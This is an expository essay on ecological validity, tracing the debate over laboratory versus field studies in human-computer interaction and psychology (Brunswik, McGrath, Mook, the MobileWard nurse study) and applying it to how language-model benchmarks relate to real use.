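# Ecological validity in human-computer interaction and in language-model benchmarks

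## Laboratory studies, field studies and benchmarks

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. Researchers have argued for decades about whether to test a system in a room they control or in the hospital ward, street or kitchen where people will use it. The argument is about ecological validity, which means roughly how closely a study's conditions and results match the real situation of interest. Much the same argument has since come up about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, but few people use a model under similar conditions.

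HCI grew out of cognitive psychology and human factors research, which fits equipment to the people who operate it. *Ways of Knowing in HCI* (Olson and Kellogg, 2014) describes early HCI research as relying on experiments and surveys. A 1983 book by Card, Moran and Newell gathered what psychologists knew about movement, perception and memory and applied it to interfaces. For instance, people recognise a command more easily than they recall it, which is a reason to prefer menus to a blank command line. In 1987 Lucy Suchman brought ethnography to HCI. Ethnographers join the life of a setting to understand how people there experience what they do, so the setting became part of what HCI studied. Both traditions are still active, and their researchers disagree about what makes a good test.

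### What happens in a usability test

Suppose a team wants to know whether people can use its tour guide for mobile phones. In the typical session that *Usability Testing for User-Centered Design* outlines, a facilitator welcomes the participant, explains the procedure, asks a few background questions and presents a scenario in which the participant has a free afternoon in the city and must find a museum that is still open. An observer takes notes while the participant works. When the participant finishes or time runs out, the facilitator asks for their opinions and pays them.

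Participants often think aloud as they work. *Using moderated usability testing*, the British government's guide for teams that build its services, recommends this as a way to learn what people are doing, thinking and feeling. Silent observation doesn't reveal why someone made a mistake. The UBC course *Research Methods in HCI* ranks thinking aloud as the most widely used evaluation method in industry, but also lists its drawbacks. Talking to oneself is awkward and hard to do while concentrating, and it may change how people carry out the task. One way to avoid the awkwardness is to seat two people at the system together and record their ordinary conversation.

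A study gives the team measurements, such as the time each task took, and a list of usability problems, which are the difficulties that users had. In *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, Kjeldskov and Skov (2014) grade such problems as cosmetic, serious or critical and note how many participants had each one.

The standard ISO 9241-11, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users, in a specified context of use, can reach specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Efficiency is how much they achieve for the time, effort, money and materials they use. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their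 goals and tasks, their equipment and other resources, and their physical, technical, social and organisational surroundings. ISO confirmed in 2023 that this edition remains current.

ISO defines usability in terms of specified users, goals and contexts of use. A note in the standard adds that usability is "not an attribute of a product", although a product's features can help to make it usable in a particular context. The tour guide app may work well for a rested visitor in a hotel lobby and be useless to a parent with a pushchair in bright sun. Under ISO's definition, calling the app usable is therefore incomplete without saying for whom, for what and where. Changing where a test takes place also changes part of what it measures.

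### In the laboratory, in the field and in the wild

A laboratory study takes place in a setting that the researchers built and control. A field study takes place where people normally use the system, and the researchers have less control. Field studies range from pure observation to field experiments, in which the researchers deliberately vary something, and deployments "in the wild", in which they hand over a working system and then intervene little.

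| | Laboratory study | Field experiment | In-the-wild deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A room or simulated environment | A real place, with an activity the researchers arrange or join | Wherever users happen to be |
| Control | High: same tasks and surroundings for everyone | Partial: researchers vary one or a few features | Low: users decide whether, when and how to use the system |
| Data | Video, logs, timings, questionnaires | Field notes, logs, interviews, often noisy recordings | Usage logs, surveys, interviews over weeks or months |
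| Cost | Usually lowest, unless the simulation is elaborate | Staff, equipment and time on site | A robust system and continuous support |

Researchers want control because it lets them work out what caused a result. Darren Gergle and Desney Tan, in their chapter of Olson and Kellogg's book, imagine a study of whether a higher frame rate makes video look smoother. The first ten people to arrive watch the high-rate version and the next ten watch the low-rate one. The high-rate group rates its video as less smooth because the people who arrived early are fussier about detail. In a laboratory, researchers can easily assign people to the two versions at random, which makes such a difference between the groups unlikely, and keep brightness and screen size constant, which rules them out as causes.

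Controlled experiments are much harder to run in the street. *It's a Jungle Out There* (Kellar, Reilly and colleagues, 2005) reports on two studies in city streets. In the first, 24 pairs of people arranged to meet in a busy shopping district, using mobile phones, handheld computers or both. The handhelds had no location service, so a researcher followed each participant and updated the map by hand, while a second researcher took notes. Wind scattered the paper forms, sunlight washed out the screens, and traffic noise made some recordings unusable. Timings varied so much that the team gave up comparing them. Because there were no power sockets, the team chose who got which equipment partly by how much battery was left, which is the sort of haphazard assignment that Gergle and Tan warn about.

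The second study took place during a real race across a city. Two pairs of racers carried software for sharing notes on a map, and a third pair had the same information but no way to share notes. It rained all morning and hardly anyone used the handhelds, so the researchers discarded most of the audio and video. The racers were nevertheless convinced that the software was wrong for a race. Kellar and colleagues considered this finding arguably more valuable than anything they could have learned in an artificial setting, though they ran no laboratory version to check.

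These kinds of study overlap. Kellar and colleagues classed their shopping-district study as an experimental simulation because they had scripted the meetings, but Kjeldskov and Skov class it as a field experiment.

Katie Siek and colleagues, in another chapter of Olson and Kellogg's book, reserve the term "deployment in the wild" for systems used by people whom the researchers do not know and who have no stake in the project. For example, IBM's researchers released a social networking site called Beehive inside the company, and it had more than 30,000 users after a year. Few research prototypes are reliable enough for this kind of deployment, and most deployments are smaller, among colleagues and friends or with recruited participants who stay in regular contact with the team.

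Siek and colleagues use the tour guide to illustrate what each setting can reveal. A laboratory session would expose confusing instructions and badly presented information, but only a deployment would show whether anybody opens the guide on the second day, or how it fits in with avoiding traffic, looking for lunch and talking to a travelling companion.

Researchers can still influence what they study when they work in the field. Siek and colleagues describe a participant in a workplace study who had to log every face-to-face conversation and sometimes skipped greeting a colleague in the morning to avoid logging it. Other participants don't use a system for weeks, then use it just before the researchers' next visit, a habit that health researchers named "parking lot compliance".

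Kjeldskov and Skov tested a handheld patient record with six nurses in each of two settings. The evaluation took 34 person-hours in a laboratory made up to look like a hospital ward and 65 in a working hospital. HCI researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the extra time produces better findings.

### McGrath's dilemma

In his 1995 essay *Methodology Matters*, the psychologist Joseph McGrath argued that no single study can maximise generality over people, precision and realism all at once. Generality over people means that the findings apply to a whole population and not only to those who took part. Precision means measuring behaviour precisely and controlling whatever else might affect it. Realism means that the situation studied resembles the one researchers care about. Mutlu's *Methodological Choices* reproduces the essay's central page for HCI students.

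He describes what happens when a researcher prioritises one of them. To gain precision, she brings people into a laboratory and fixes the conditions, which makes the situation less natural and narrows the range of people to whom the findings apply. If she chooses realism and observes a natural setting, she loses control over the conditions and learns only about the people in that setting. A well-designed sample survey gives her generality, but her respondents answer questions away from the situation she is asking about, she can cover only a few behaviours, and she cannot control outside factors that may affect the answers.

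McGrath arranged eight research strategies in a circle to show the trade-off between precision, realism and generality. Precision is highest in laboratory experiments and in judgment studies, where people assess a set of materials. Realism is highest in field studies, and generality in sample surveys and formal theory. These three regions are far apart on the circle, so choosing a strategy closer to one means moving away from the other two.

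McGrath held that no study could, even in principle, maximise generalisability, precision and realism at once. MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* more mildly calls this "virtually impossible". Google, Microsoft and Facebook routinely run online experiments that show different versions of a page to different groups of users, which combines random assignment with real use on a very large scale. But the logs seldom record why somebody clicked, and they cover only the company's own users. The dilemma concerns only maxima, so a careless study can still improve on all three counts at once, given more money and thought.

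McGrath advised researchers to combine methods with different weaknesses and to read each study alongside others on the same question. HCI researchers have at least not settled on one method. In *A longitudinal review of mobile HCI research methods*, Kjeldskov and Paay (2012) classified 144 papers from 2009 on mobile systems and found laboratory experiments in 49% of them and field studies in 35%, with some papers using both.

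### How a benchmark works

This invented example of a language-model benchmark item asks something a tour guide should be able to answer. A museum closes at 17:00 and admits nobody in the last 45 minutes. A full visit takes 90 minutes. What is the latest time a visitor can enter and still complete the visit? The options are (A) 14:45, (B) 15:30, (C) 16:15 and (D) 17:00, and the answer key lists B.

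A script combines the question with a fixed instruction, such as a request to reply with one letter, to form the prompt. It sends the prompt to the model through a programming interface meant for other software, and the model returns text. For each call, the model has no record of the previous item, no earlier conversation and no stored facts about a user. This kind of testing is called offline evaluation.

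Next comes the scoring rule. For a multiple-choice item the script looks for the letter in the reply and gives 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. Other benchmarks run the code that a model has written and check whether it works, or have a second language model grade a long answer against a list of criteria. The benchmark score is the average over all N items:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

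where s₁ is the mark on the first item, and so on. A model that gets 430 of 500 items right scores 0.86, or 86%. If the 500 items are a random draw from some larger pool, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), about 1.6 percentage points, so the score on the whole pool probably lies between 83% and 89%. That margin covers the luck of the draw from the pool. It gives no information about whether the pool resembles anything that people ask.

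In McGrath's terms, a benchmark is strong on precision, like a laboratory study. Every model gets the same items in the same words, and anyone with the script can easily repeat the test. Unlike a usability test, though, a benchmark run has no participant, and the item writer has already done what a user would have to do. For a question about visiting a museum, the writer has noticed that closing time matters, found the relevant facts and put them into a clear question, whereas a tourist is more likely to type "do we still have time for the museum?"

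A benchmark's makers can fairly reply that they set out to measure what a model can do, not its usability in ISO's sense, so leaving out the tourist is not a flaw. Problems arise when people use the score to predict how well the model will serve its users. People are tempted to do this because most of these models are general-purpose, so their developers do not fix the task. The same model may correct a spreadsheet formula, explain a lease and discuss a rash within an hour, for people with nothing in common. The developers of such a model therefore have no list of intended users, goals and contexts of use like the one a tour guide's designers can write.

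HCI researchers have spent decades trying to remedy the artificiality of laboratory studies. They have borrowed tasks from real work, recreated hospital wards in the laboratory and compared how people behave there with how they behave outside it. If a benchmark resembles a laboratory study, and everyday use of a released model resembles the field, can the same remedies work for benchmarks?

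## What "ecological validity" means

"Ecological validity" has been used in at least three senses, and a test can do well in one and badly in another. HCI researchers use it to mean a match with the real situation. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s, used it for how well a cue indicates something else, such as how well grey hair indicates age. In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, gave it another meaning, which depends on how participants experience the study they are in.

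### Brunswik's lens model

Brunswik studied how people and animals judge things they cannot observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains his account, the lens model, with the example of guessing a stranger's age. The observer infers the age, which Brunswik called the distal variable, from proximal cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. In Brunswik's diagram, the cues fan out from the age and converge in the observer's judgment, like rays of light passing through a lens.

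The model has three correlations. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the distal variable, for example between grey hair and age. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgments, so it is high if her guesses follow hair colour closely. Achievement is the correlation between her judgments and the true ages. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of cues rather than experiments, so a low value means only that the cue is a poor guide, not that the research is flawed.

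Observers can switch cues when one is missing. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who must predict whether the defendant will abscond. The judge may rely on the defendant's ties to the community. If the file doesn't mention them, the judge may use age instead, believing that the two are related. Brunswik thought that such substitution was central to how people cope with an uncertain world, and that many experiments did not allow it.

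An invented example illustrates what worried him. A village has 100 inhabitants, half of them over 50. Forty of the older people have grey hair, and so do ten of the younger ones. An observer who takes everybody with grey hair to be over 50, and everybody else to be younger, is right about 80 people. With age group and hair colour each coded as 0 or 1, the correlation between them is

r = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

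A psychologist then tests the observer in a factorial experiment, which includes every combination of the variables' values. She photographs 50 older and 50 younger people and uses wigs to give half of each group grey hair.

| | Village | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50, grey hair | 40 | 25 |
| Over 50, other hair | 10 | 25 |
| Under 50, grey hair | 10 | 25 |
| Under 50, other hair | 40 | 25 |
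| Correlation of hair with age | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct guesses from hair alone | 80 | 50 |

The observer uses the same rule in both places, but her achievement drops from 0.6 to 0. Anyone who saw only the experimental result would conclude that she cannot judge age at all.

In the village, grey hair and wrinkles tend to go together, so the observer's guesses don't reveal which of them she relied on. The wigs let the psychologist separate the two and measure the influence of each. Her experiment is a good way to find out whether hair colour sways the observer, but it doesn't work well for measuring how accurately the observer guesses in the village. Brunswik wanted to separate the influences statistically afterwards, but Dhami and colleagues point out that the techniques for this have problems of their own.

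In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Brunswik called what the wigs do the "artificial untying" of variables. In one of his examples, a study of rats pulling strings, researchers combined three levels of each of five variables and gave each of the 243 combinations to a single rat. Experimenters can also tie variables together artificially. If two lines are at the same distance from the viewer, the longer line always casts the longer image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell which of the two lengths the viewer is responding to. In the learning experiments of Brunswik's day, rats might always find food behind the black door and never behind the white one, a certainty that few animals meet outside a laboratory.

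### Representative design

Brunswik proposed sampling situations as carefully as people. He accused psychologists of a double standard because they insisted on a proper sample of participants before drawing conclusions about a population, but gave no such thought to the objects and tasks they put in front of those participants. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, illustrates this with research on how accurately people judge one another's character. Researchers would recruit 50 to several hundred judges and then, too often, give them only one person to judge. Such a study can support conclusions only about how accurately judges in general assess that one person.

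In a representative design, researchers define the set of situations to which they want to generalise, draw a sample from it, preferably at random, and leave the correlations among the variables as they find them. Brunswik tried this with one student. As Dhami and colleagues recount, an experimenter followed her about her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. In the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99. The range of sizes helps explain this high correlation, since the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Some of her estimates were wrong by a factor of three or four, but such errors barely lower the correlation over so wide a range.

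Brunswik also calculated the correlation between the size of an object and the size of its image on the retina. It was 0.70 across all 93 situations, but only 0.14 across the 59 in which the object was larger than 10 centimetres. Both figures come from the same student's ordinary life, so even a correlation measured in everyday surroundings depends on which situations the researcher includes.

Brunswik admitted that carrying out the method in full would take larger projects than experimental psychologists had ever attempted. His own study sampled situations well but hardly sampled people, although the experimenter's estimates agreed closely with the student's. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) acknowledge in *Keep it real* that rare events are another difficulty, because a sample that follows natural frequencies contains few of them. Hammond took the practical objections less seriously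 and expected recordings to make sampling easier, for instance by letting researchers replay radar images to weather forecasters.

Brunswik's idea applies readily to benchmarks, and researchers have since used it to sample descriptions of medical symptoms. He was concerned with the pool from which items are drawn, rather than with chance variation in which ones are picked. Developers can train a language model on text from a vast range of sources and still test it on a narrow set of tidy questions, much as psychologists once recruited hundreds of judges but gave them only one person to judge.

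### How the meaning changed

Representative design concerns the relation between an experiment and the situations outside it, which is roughly what people now mean by ecological validity. Hammond, who had spent decades promoting Brunswik's work, regarded the new usage as a corruption. He thought somebody had started it casually in the early 1970s, but it is older. In a footnote, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) defined ecological validity as appropriate generalisation from the laboratory to situations outside experiments, and credited the definition to Brunswik.

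Hammond found it ironic that psychologists, who had mostly ignored representative design, were now demanding it under the wrong name, "ecological validity". He also objected that Brunswik's method requires researchers to say which situations they are sampling, whereas anyone can claim that an experiment has "a lot of ecological validity" without specifying any.

*Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* (Pinson, Janowski and Gross, 2025) illustrates how loosely engineers use the term. It examined 118 papers from IEEE, a large publisher of engineering research, that had the term in the title or abstract. In 44, the term never appeared in the body of the paper, and another 37 used it without defining it. Fifteen used it to mean similarity to everyday conditions, 11 to mean that results generalise, and only four to mean something like Brunswik's correlation.

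Pinson and colleagues want engineers to drop the term. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, is more relaxed, arguing that ideas inevitably change as people discuss them. He defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them. Brunswik's sense probably can't be revived outside the study of perception and judgment. The "or" in Schmuckler's definition is a problem for the everyday sense, because a study can resemble a situation without its results holding there.

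### What the participant thinks is going on

Bronfenbrenner asked whether participants experience a research setting as having the properties the researcher assumes it has. A strange laboratory room has ecological validity in this sense for a study of how young children react to strange rooms. It is a poor choice for a study of how they behave at home, because the strangeness makes them more anxious and less socially capable.

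Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, had already raised a similar worry about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants they were helping with a memory study and had them give another person electric shocks, supposedly of up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Most participants continued to the end when the victim was out of sight, and Milgram took this as evidence of how readily people obey authority. Orne and Holland suspected that many had seen through the deception, because the experimenter sat calmly taking notes while somebody protested in the next room, and people generally expect scientists not to harm volunteers for a minor memory study. They compared the participants to an audience member who releases the blade of a stage magician's guillotine.

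Obedience was 66% when the victim only banged on the wall, 62.5% when participants could hear screams, 40% when he was close by and 30% when they had to hold his hand. Milgram attributed the decline to the victim's closeness. Orne and Holland argued that a good actor was more convincing at close quarters. The percentages fit either explanation, and Orne and Holland criticized Milgram for presenting no data on what participants believed.

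*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that whether results carry over beyond a study depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting than on its surface realism. In a usability test, for example, a team may furnish a room as a hotel lobby and hand the participant a city map, but if she thinks she is taking an exam, she will read the on-screen instructions more carefully than a tourist would.

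### Telling the kinds of validity apart

Pinson and colleagues recommend using "realism" to describe how a study is run and "validity" to describe what its results support. A study has mundane realism if its conditions look like everyday ones, and psychological realism if its task triggers the same mental processes as the everyday version. The table applies these and some related terms to the tour guide app from the usability test.

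| Term | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological validity (Brunswik) | How well does a cue predict the thing it indicates? | A long queue outside the museum goes with a long wait |
| Ecological validity (Bronfenbrenner) | Do participants experience the setting as the researchers assume? | The participant feels like a visitor with a free afternoon |
| Ecological validity (everyday sense) | Do the conditions and results match the real situation? | The test takes place on a busy street, and tourists there have the same difficulties |
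| Internal validity | Did the feature that the researchers varied cause the difference? | The new menu, and not a quicker group of people, shortened the task |
| External validity | Does the result hold for other people, tasks, places and times? | Retired visitors in another city have the same difficulty |
| Construct validity | Does the test measure what it claims to measure? | Short times reflect a clear design, not prior knowledge of the city |
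| Face validity | Does the test look suitable to those who see it? | Museum staff think the tasks are sensible |

Face validity is the easiest to improve but guarantees the least. Suppose someone rewrites a benchmark question about closing times to begin "Anna is on holiday with her two children". The question looks more realistic, but the model still receives every fact it needs in a clear order and does the same arithmetic.

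Neuropsychologists, who test people with brain injuries and other conditions, have had to deal with the difference between resemblance and prediction. They want to know whether a patient can cook or shop for food, but many of their tests use abstract material. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes two responses. Some researchers build tests out of everyday activities or simulate them in virtual reality. Others keep existing tests and check whether the scores correlate with how patients behave and what they report. An abstract test that passes this check is more useful to a clinician than a simulated supermarket that nobody has checked against how patients shop in real life.

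Such checks need data from outside the laboratory, and Pinson and colleagues warn that these data are often missing, or altered by the act of observing people. Without them, the claim that a more realistic design has improved external validity is a theory, and researchers who make it should explain why they believe it.

### Which real world?

Schmuckler proposed judging ecological validity on three dimensions: the stimuli participants receive, the task they perform or response they give, and the setting. A study of aggression in children might score well on all three if researchers watched real quarrels in a school playground. Most studies do well on some dimensions and poorly on others. A benchmark could use questions that tourists had actually typed, which makes the stimuli natural, but require the model to answer with a single letter and no earlier conversation. Judging each dimension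 separately at least makes it clear which part of a test a critic objects to.

Researchers still have to decide what counts as natural on each dimension. Holleman and colleagues trace disagreement about this to a dispute in the 1890s. Edward Thorndike had put hungry cats in boxes they could open by pushing a latch, and found that they escaped faster after several trials. Wesley Mills replied that a cat in a small enclosure cannot be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without saying what made them unsuitable.

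Complexity is no easier to rate than naturalness. Vision scientists use blurred striped patches as stimuli because the patches have an exact mathematical description. Holleman and colleagues ask whether such a patch is simpler than a photograph of zebras. A participant may see a dull, stripy blob, but a neuroscientist sees many unsolved questions about the brain. There is no agreed way to measure either quality, let alone to add up scores on three dimensions. Schmuckler presents these scales as Holleman and colleagues' proposal, though they set them out mainly to criticise them.

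Their deeper objection is that the phrase "real world" does not refer to any particular context. In one study they discuss, pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers wrote that they could not generalise about how much people look at their partners in any given "real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that there is no such category of behaviour to generalise about. People bake cakes, share meals, sit in waiting rooms and browse garage sales, and may look at each other differently in each case. Researchers should therefore name the context they are interested in and show how the experiment represents it.

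This advice could leave psychologists with a separate set of findings for each activity. Holleman and colleagues hope that comparing well-described contexts will show which patterns are general and which are local, but researchers would have to run all those studies first. HCI researchers are in a better position than most because ISO's definition of usability already requires them to specify a context of use. A developer who says that a general-purpose language model does well "in the real world" has not specified a context of use.

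### What artificial experiments can establish

Some researchers reject the demand for realism. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that experimenters often aren't trying to predict everyday life from the laboratory. They may be testing a theory about what should happen there, or showing that something can occur, even if it rarely does. This defence fits Thorndike's boxes. Cats don't need to work such latches in ordinary life, but their shrinking escape times are evidence that they can learn from reward.

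Mook added that artificial conditions sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If people cannot find the search button on the tour guide in a quiet room, with nothing else to do, there is little reason to expect them to find it on a noisy street.

Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) argued similarly in *Beyond External Validity* that, in consumer research, external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory. Nastase and colleagues agree that controlled experiments are necessary for testing hypotheses, but they worry about where the hypotheses come from. Early research on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, used simple edges at various angles and produced an orderly account of how its cells respond. Later researchers found that the cells respond substantially differently to natural scenes. If scientists take each new hypothesis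 from the previous artificial experiment, they can keep confirming a theory that explains little outside the laboratory.

Mook's defence covers many claims about computer systems. If one participant deletes a file while trying to save it, the interface allows that mistake, however unusual the test room. If a language model works out the latest time to enter a museum, it can do that calculation, whether or not any tourist would word the question that way. A single contrived conversation is enough to show that someone can talk a model into giving dangerous advice.

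Even these claims need construct validity. If the model's training data included the museum question and its answer, a correct reply may show only that the model memorized them.

The defence is much weaker for claims that something cannot happen. A model that fails the museum question might have answered a differently worded one, and 500 test prompts without dangerous advice do not rule out such advice in other conversations. The defence does not support claims about how often something happens or to whom. Artificial items can show that model A scored higher than model B on those items, but the claim that model A will get more tourists to the museum on time is a prediction about people whom nobody has yet observed. Whether a laboratory result carries over to them is an empirical question, which HCI researchers have tried to answer by evaluating the same system in the laboratory and in the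 field.

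## What HCI found by comparing laboratory and field

The direct way to find out whether laboratory results carry over to the field is to evaluate one system in both settings and compare the results. Few researchers had done this for mobile devices by the early 2000s. Kjeldskov and Stage (2004) cite a survey of research from 2000 to 2002 in which 71% of mobile system evaluations were laboratory experiments, even though many researchers assumed that such evaluations belonged in the field. Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004) tested that assumption in *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, whose findings started a decade-long argument. Nurses tried the handheld patient record in both a laboratory and a hospital.

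### Twelve nurses and a patient record

The system, called MobileWard, ran on a pocket computer and supported nurses on their morning round. It listed each nurse's patients and showed who needed their temperature, blood pressure or pulse taken. When a nurse entered a ward, the screen switched to the patients in that room. To record a reading, the nurse first had to scan the barcode on the patient's wristband. The prototype couldn't sense all of this, so a researcher with a second pocket computer triggered events such as the change of room.

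For the laboratory evaluation, the team furnished two rooms on either side of a hallway with beds and tables, and three students played the patients. Six nurses from a large regional hospital thought aloud as they worked through tasks based on a field study of a real ward. Each session took 20 to 40 minutes. Ceiling cameras filmed the rooms, and a tiny wireless camera clipped to the device filmed its screen.

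Six other nurses used MobileWard during their ordinary morning work with real patients at the Hospital of Frederikshavn in Denmark. Nobody assigned them tasks. They thought aloud when they could, and a researcher asked them questions in the hallway between patients. These sessions lasted 15 minutes on average. For ethical reasons the team could not film the patients, so it recorded only the picture from the clip-on camera.

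Two pairs of usability researchers then watched all the recordings in random order. Each pair agreed on a list of problems, and the four of them merged the two lists into one with 37 entries.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Critical problems (8 in total) | 8 | 7 |
| Serious problems (19 in total) | 18 | 10 |
| Cosmetic problems (10 in total) | 10 | 6 |
| All problems (37 in total) | 36 | 23 |
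| Average number per nurse | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| Person-hours for the whole evaluation | 34 | 65 |

Fourteen problems came up only in the laboratory and one only in the field, where some of the hospital nurses were unsure whether the data they had entered were valid and whether the system had saved them. None of the laboratory nurses raised this, presumably because nobody would come to harm if a student's pulse reading went missing. Kjeldskov and colleagues accepted that this pointed to some lack of realism in their laboratory, but concluded that going into the field had added very little. They suggested that researchers might do better to spend expensive field time earlier, learning what a system should do.

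The field evaluation took extra effort mostly because of planning, travel, setting up the portable recording equipment and loading the system with real data. Its sessions were shorter than those in the laboratory, which may partly explain why they produced fewer problems. If a laboratory session averaged 30 minutes, the nurses there ran into about 0.6 problems a minute, compared with almost 0.8 at the hospital. This comparison is crude, since people usually run into fewer new problems as a session goes on. The evaluators also had less information from the hospital recordings, which didn't show the room and probably included less thinking aloud.

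The hospital nurses also chose what to do. None of them used the note-taking feature, and the researchers could not make them try it, so they had no trouble with it. A laboratory task can send every participant to a feature that people seldom open, which helps researchers find faults but misleads them about how much those faults matter. The team told all 12 nurses that they could use either a finger or the attached pen. Only laboratory nurses chose the pen, and most of those who did had difficulty putting it down between tasks. If nurses on a ward never pick up the pen, this problem exists only in the test. Kjeldskov and colleagues acknowledged that some of the extra problems found in the laboratory might not occur in real use, and that their data could not show whether this was so.

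Counting a problem as found if anyone had it also hides large differences. All six hospital nurses were confused by the automatic switching between rooms or did not understand it, compared with only one laboratory nurse, but the totals count the problem once for each setting. A developer deciding what to fix first would have treated it as urgent after the hospital sessions and might have ignored it after the laboratory ones. The researchers thought that nurses doing safety-critical work disliked giving up control of the screen, which is easier to tolerate when the patients are healthy students.

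The laboratory in this study was also unusually realistic, because its participants were working nurses and its tasks came from observing a ward. The study therefore compared a hospital with a careful imitation of one, which the researchers could build only because someone had already done fieldwork. Its results offer little support for testing a hospital system in an ordinary office with whoever is available.

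### What other comparisons found

The paper caused a heated debate at the conference where it was presented. In a 2014 review, Kjeldskov and Skov went through the publications citing it and found 16 that compared laboratory and field evaluations of mobile systems. Some supported the original result and others contradicted it.

Anne Kaikkonen and colleagues at Nokia ran one of the larger comparisons in 2005. Twenty people tried a phone application for transferring files in a laboratory, and another 20 tried it in a city centre at rush hour. According to the abstract on the UXPA Journal's page *Articles by Anne Kaikkonen*, the same problems appeared in both places, although some were more frequent in one than in the other. The field test took twice as long. The team concluded that a laboratory seems sufficient for studying the user interface and navigation, a conclusion that does not extend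 to the application as a whole.

Kjeldskov and Stage had people use a mobile system while sitting at a table, while moving around a laboratory in various ways, and while walking along a pedestrian street. Sitting at the table exposed the most problems, but many of the additional ones were cosmetic. Perhaps people are more likely to notice minor flaws, such as a badly placed label, when they don't have to watch where they are going.

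Henry Duh and colleagues obtained the opposite result in 2006. They compared people seated at a table with people on a train and found additional problems on the train. Also in 2006, Christian Nielsen and colleagues answered the 2004 paper with one titled *It's Worth the Hassle!* They too found more problems in the field, but, as Kjeldskov and Skov point out, their field was a warehouse at a technical school, where apprentices used the system under controlled conditions. This setting closely resembled the imitation ward that Kjeldskov and Skov had called a laboratory, while Nielsen's laboratory was a room in which participants sat at a table. Nielsen's results are therefore compatible with those of the 2004 paper. A realistic simulation exposed more problems than a table did in Nielsen's study, and about as many kinds of problem as a hospital did, or more, in the 2004 study.

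In 2005, Lynne Baillie and Raimund Schatz found higher ratings for overall usability in the field than in the laboratory, although noise and distraction might have been expected to lower ratings in the field. Their field site was the area just outside their research centre, so it may have been fairly comfortable, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a system always gets better ratings in a laboratory.

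*Interaction in 4-Second Bursts* (Oulasvirta, Tamminen and colleagues, 2005) provides the most detailed evidence that people behave differently in the laboratory and the field. Twenty-eight people looked up information on a mobile phone's web browser in nine situations around Helsinki, including a metro car, a café, a busy street and a quiet, windowless laboratory room. Small cameras recorded the phone's screen, the participant's eyes and the surroundings. The researchers focused on the wait for a page to load, which averaged 16 seconds and varied unpredictably. Participants could look elsewhere during the wait, but had to keep checking the phone if they wanted to continue promptly.

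When people in the laboratory looked away while a page loaded, they had first watched the phone for about 14 seconds. On the busy street, this fell to less than 6 seconds. They looked away less than once per page in the laboratory and about eight times on the street, and the share of loading time they spent looking at their surroundings rose from 5% to 51%. Participants often slowed down to keep using the phone. When the researchers told them to hurry, the share of time they spent looking at their surroundings fell only slightly, from 20% to 17%. This suggests that they put finding their way and avoiding collisions ahead of finishing the search.

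The same people took part in all nine situations, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain these results. The researchers' predictions of how demanding each situation would be were partly wrong. Participants looked away from the phone more often in a café than on an escalator, where the researchers had expected more glances away. This may be because participants in the café were taking turns in a conversation.

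Oulasvirta and colleagues thought their figures probably understated the difference. Participants held the phone the whole time and knew somebody was evaluating them, both of which would make them look at it more than usual. In the laboratory, pages often finished loading before anyone's attention wandered. The researchers also noted that people would normally be reluctant to search the web while hurrying along a busy street for a bus. Some of the behaviour they measured may therefore be rare.

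They didn't analyse errors, so their findings do not contradict Kaikkonen's. An application can have the same confusing menu in a laboratory and on a street, but people on the street have to read it in glances of a few seconds. The two settings would produce similar lists of problems even though the experience of using the application would be quite different.

In 2007 Yvonne Rogers and colleagues argued in a reply, *Why It's Worth the Hassle*, that laboratory methods and measures do not capture the complexity of the places where people use technology. Kjeldskov and Skov single out one example from the reply, in which seasonal changes in the physical surroundings considerably affected people's experience of a system. A study lasting a morning in a laboratory or two days in a hospital would not reveal such an effect.

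### Why the results conflict

These studies used the word "field" for very different places. Kjeldskov and Skov list a seat on a train, a busy city centre, shops and a sports stadium. One team used two rooms in the same school, calling one the laboratory and the other the field. Laboratories varied just as widely, from a table and chair to a room that resembled part of a stadium. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether "the field" reveals more problems even though each is right about the places they compared. Stating the context of use, as ISO's definition of usability requires, would have helped prevent this confusion.

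Nobody repeated the original experiment. Every later team changed the system, the participants or the settings, often all three, then presented its results as confirming or refuting the 2004 paper. Kjeldskov and Skov blame a research culture that rewards novelty. Without a replication, nobody can tell how much of the original result was specific to hospitals, to this prototype or to these 12 nurses.

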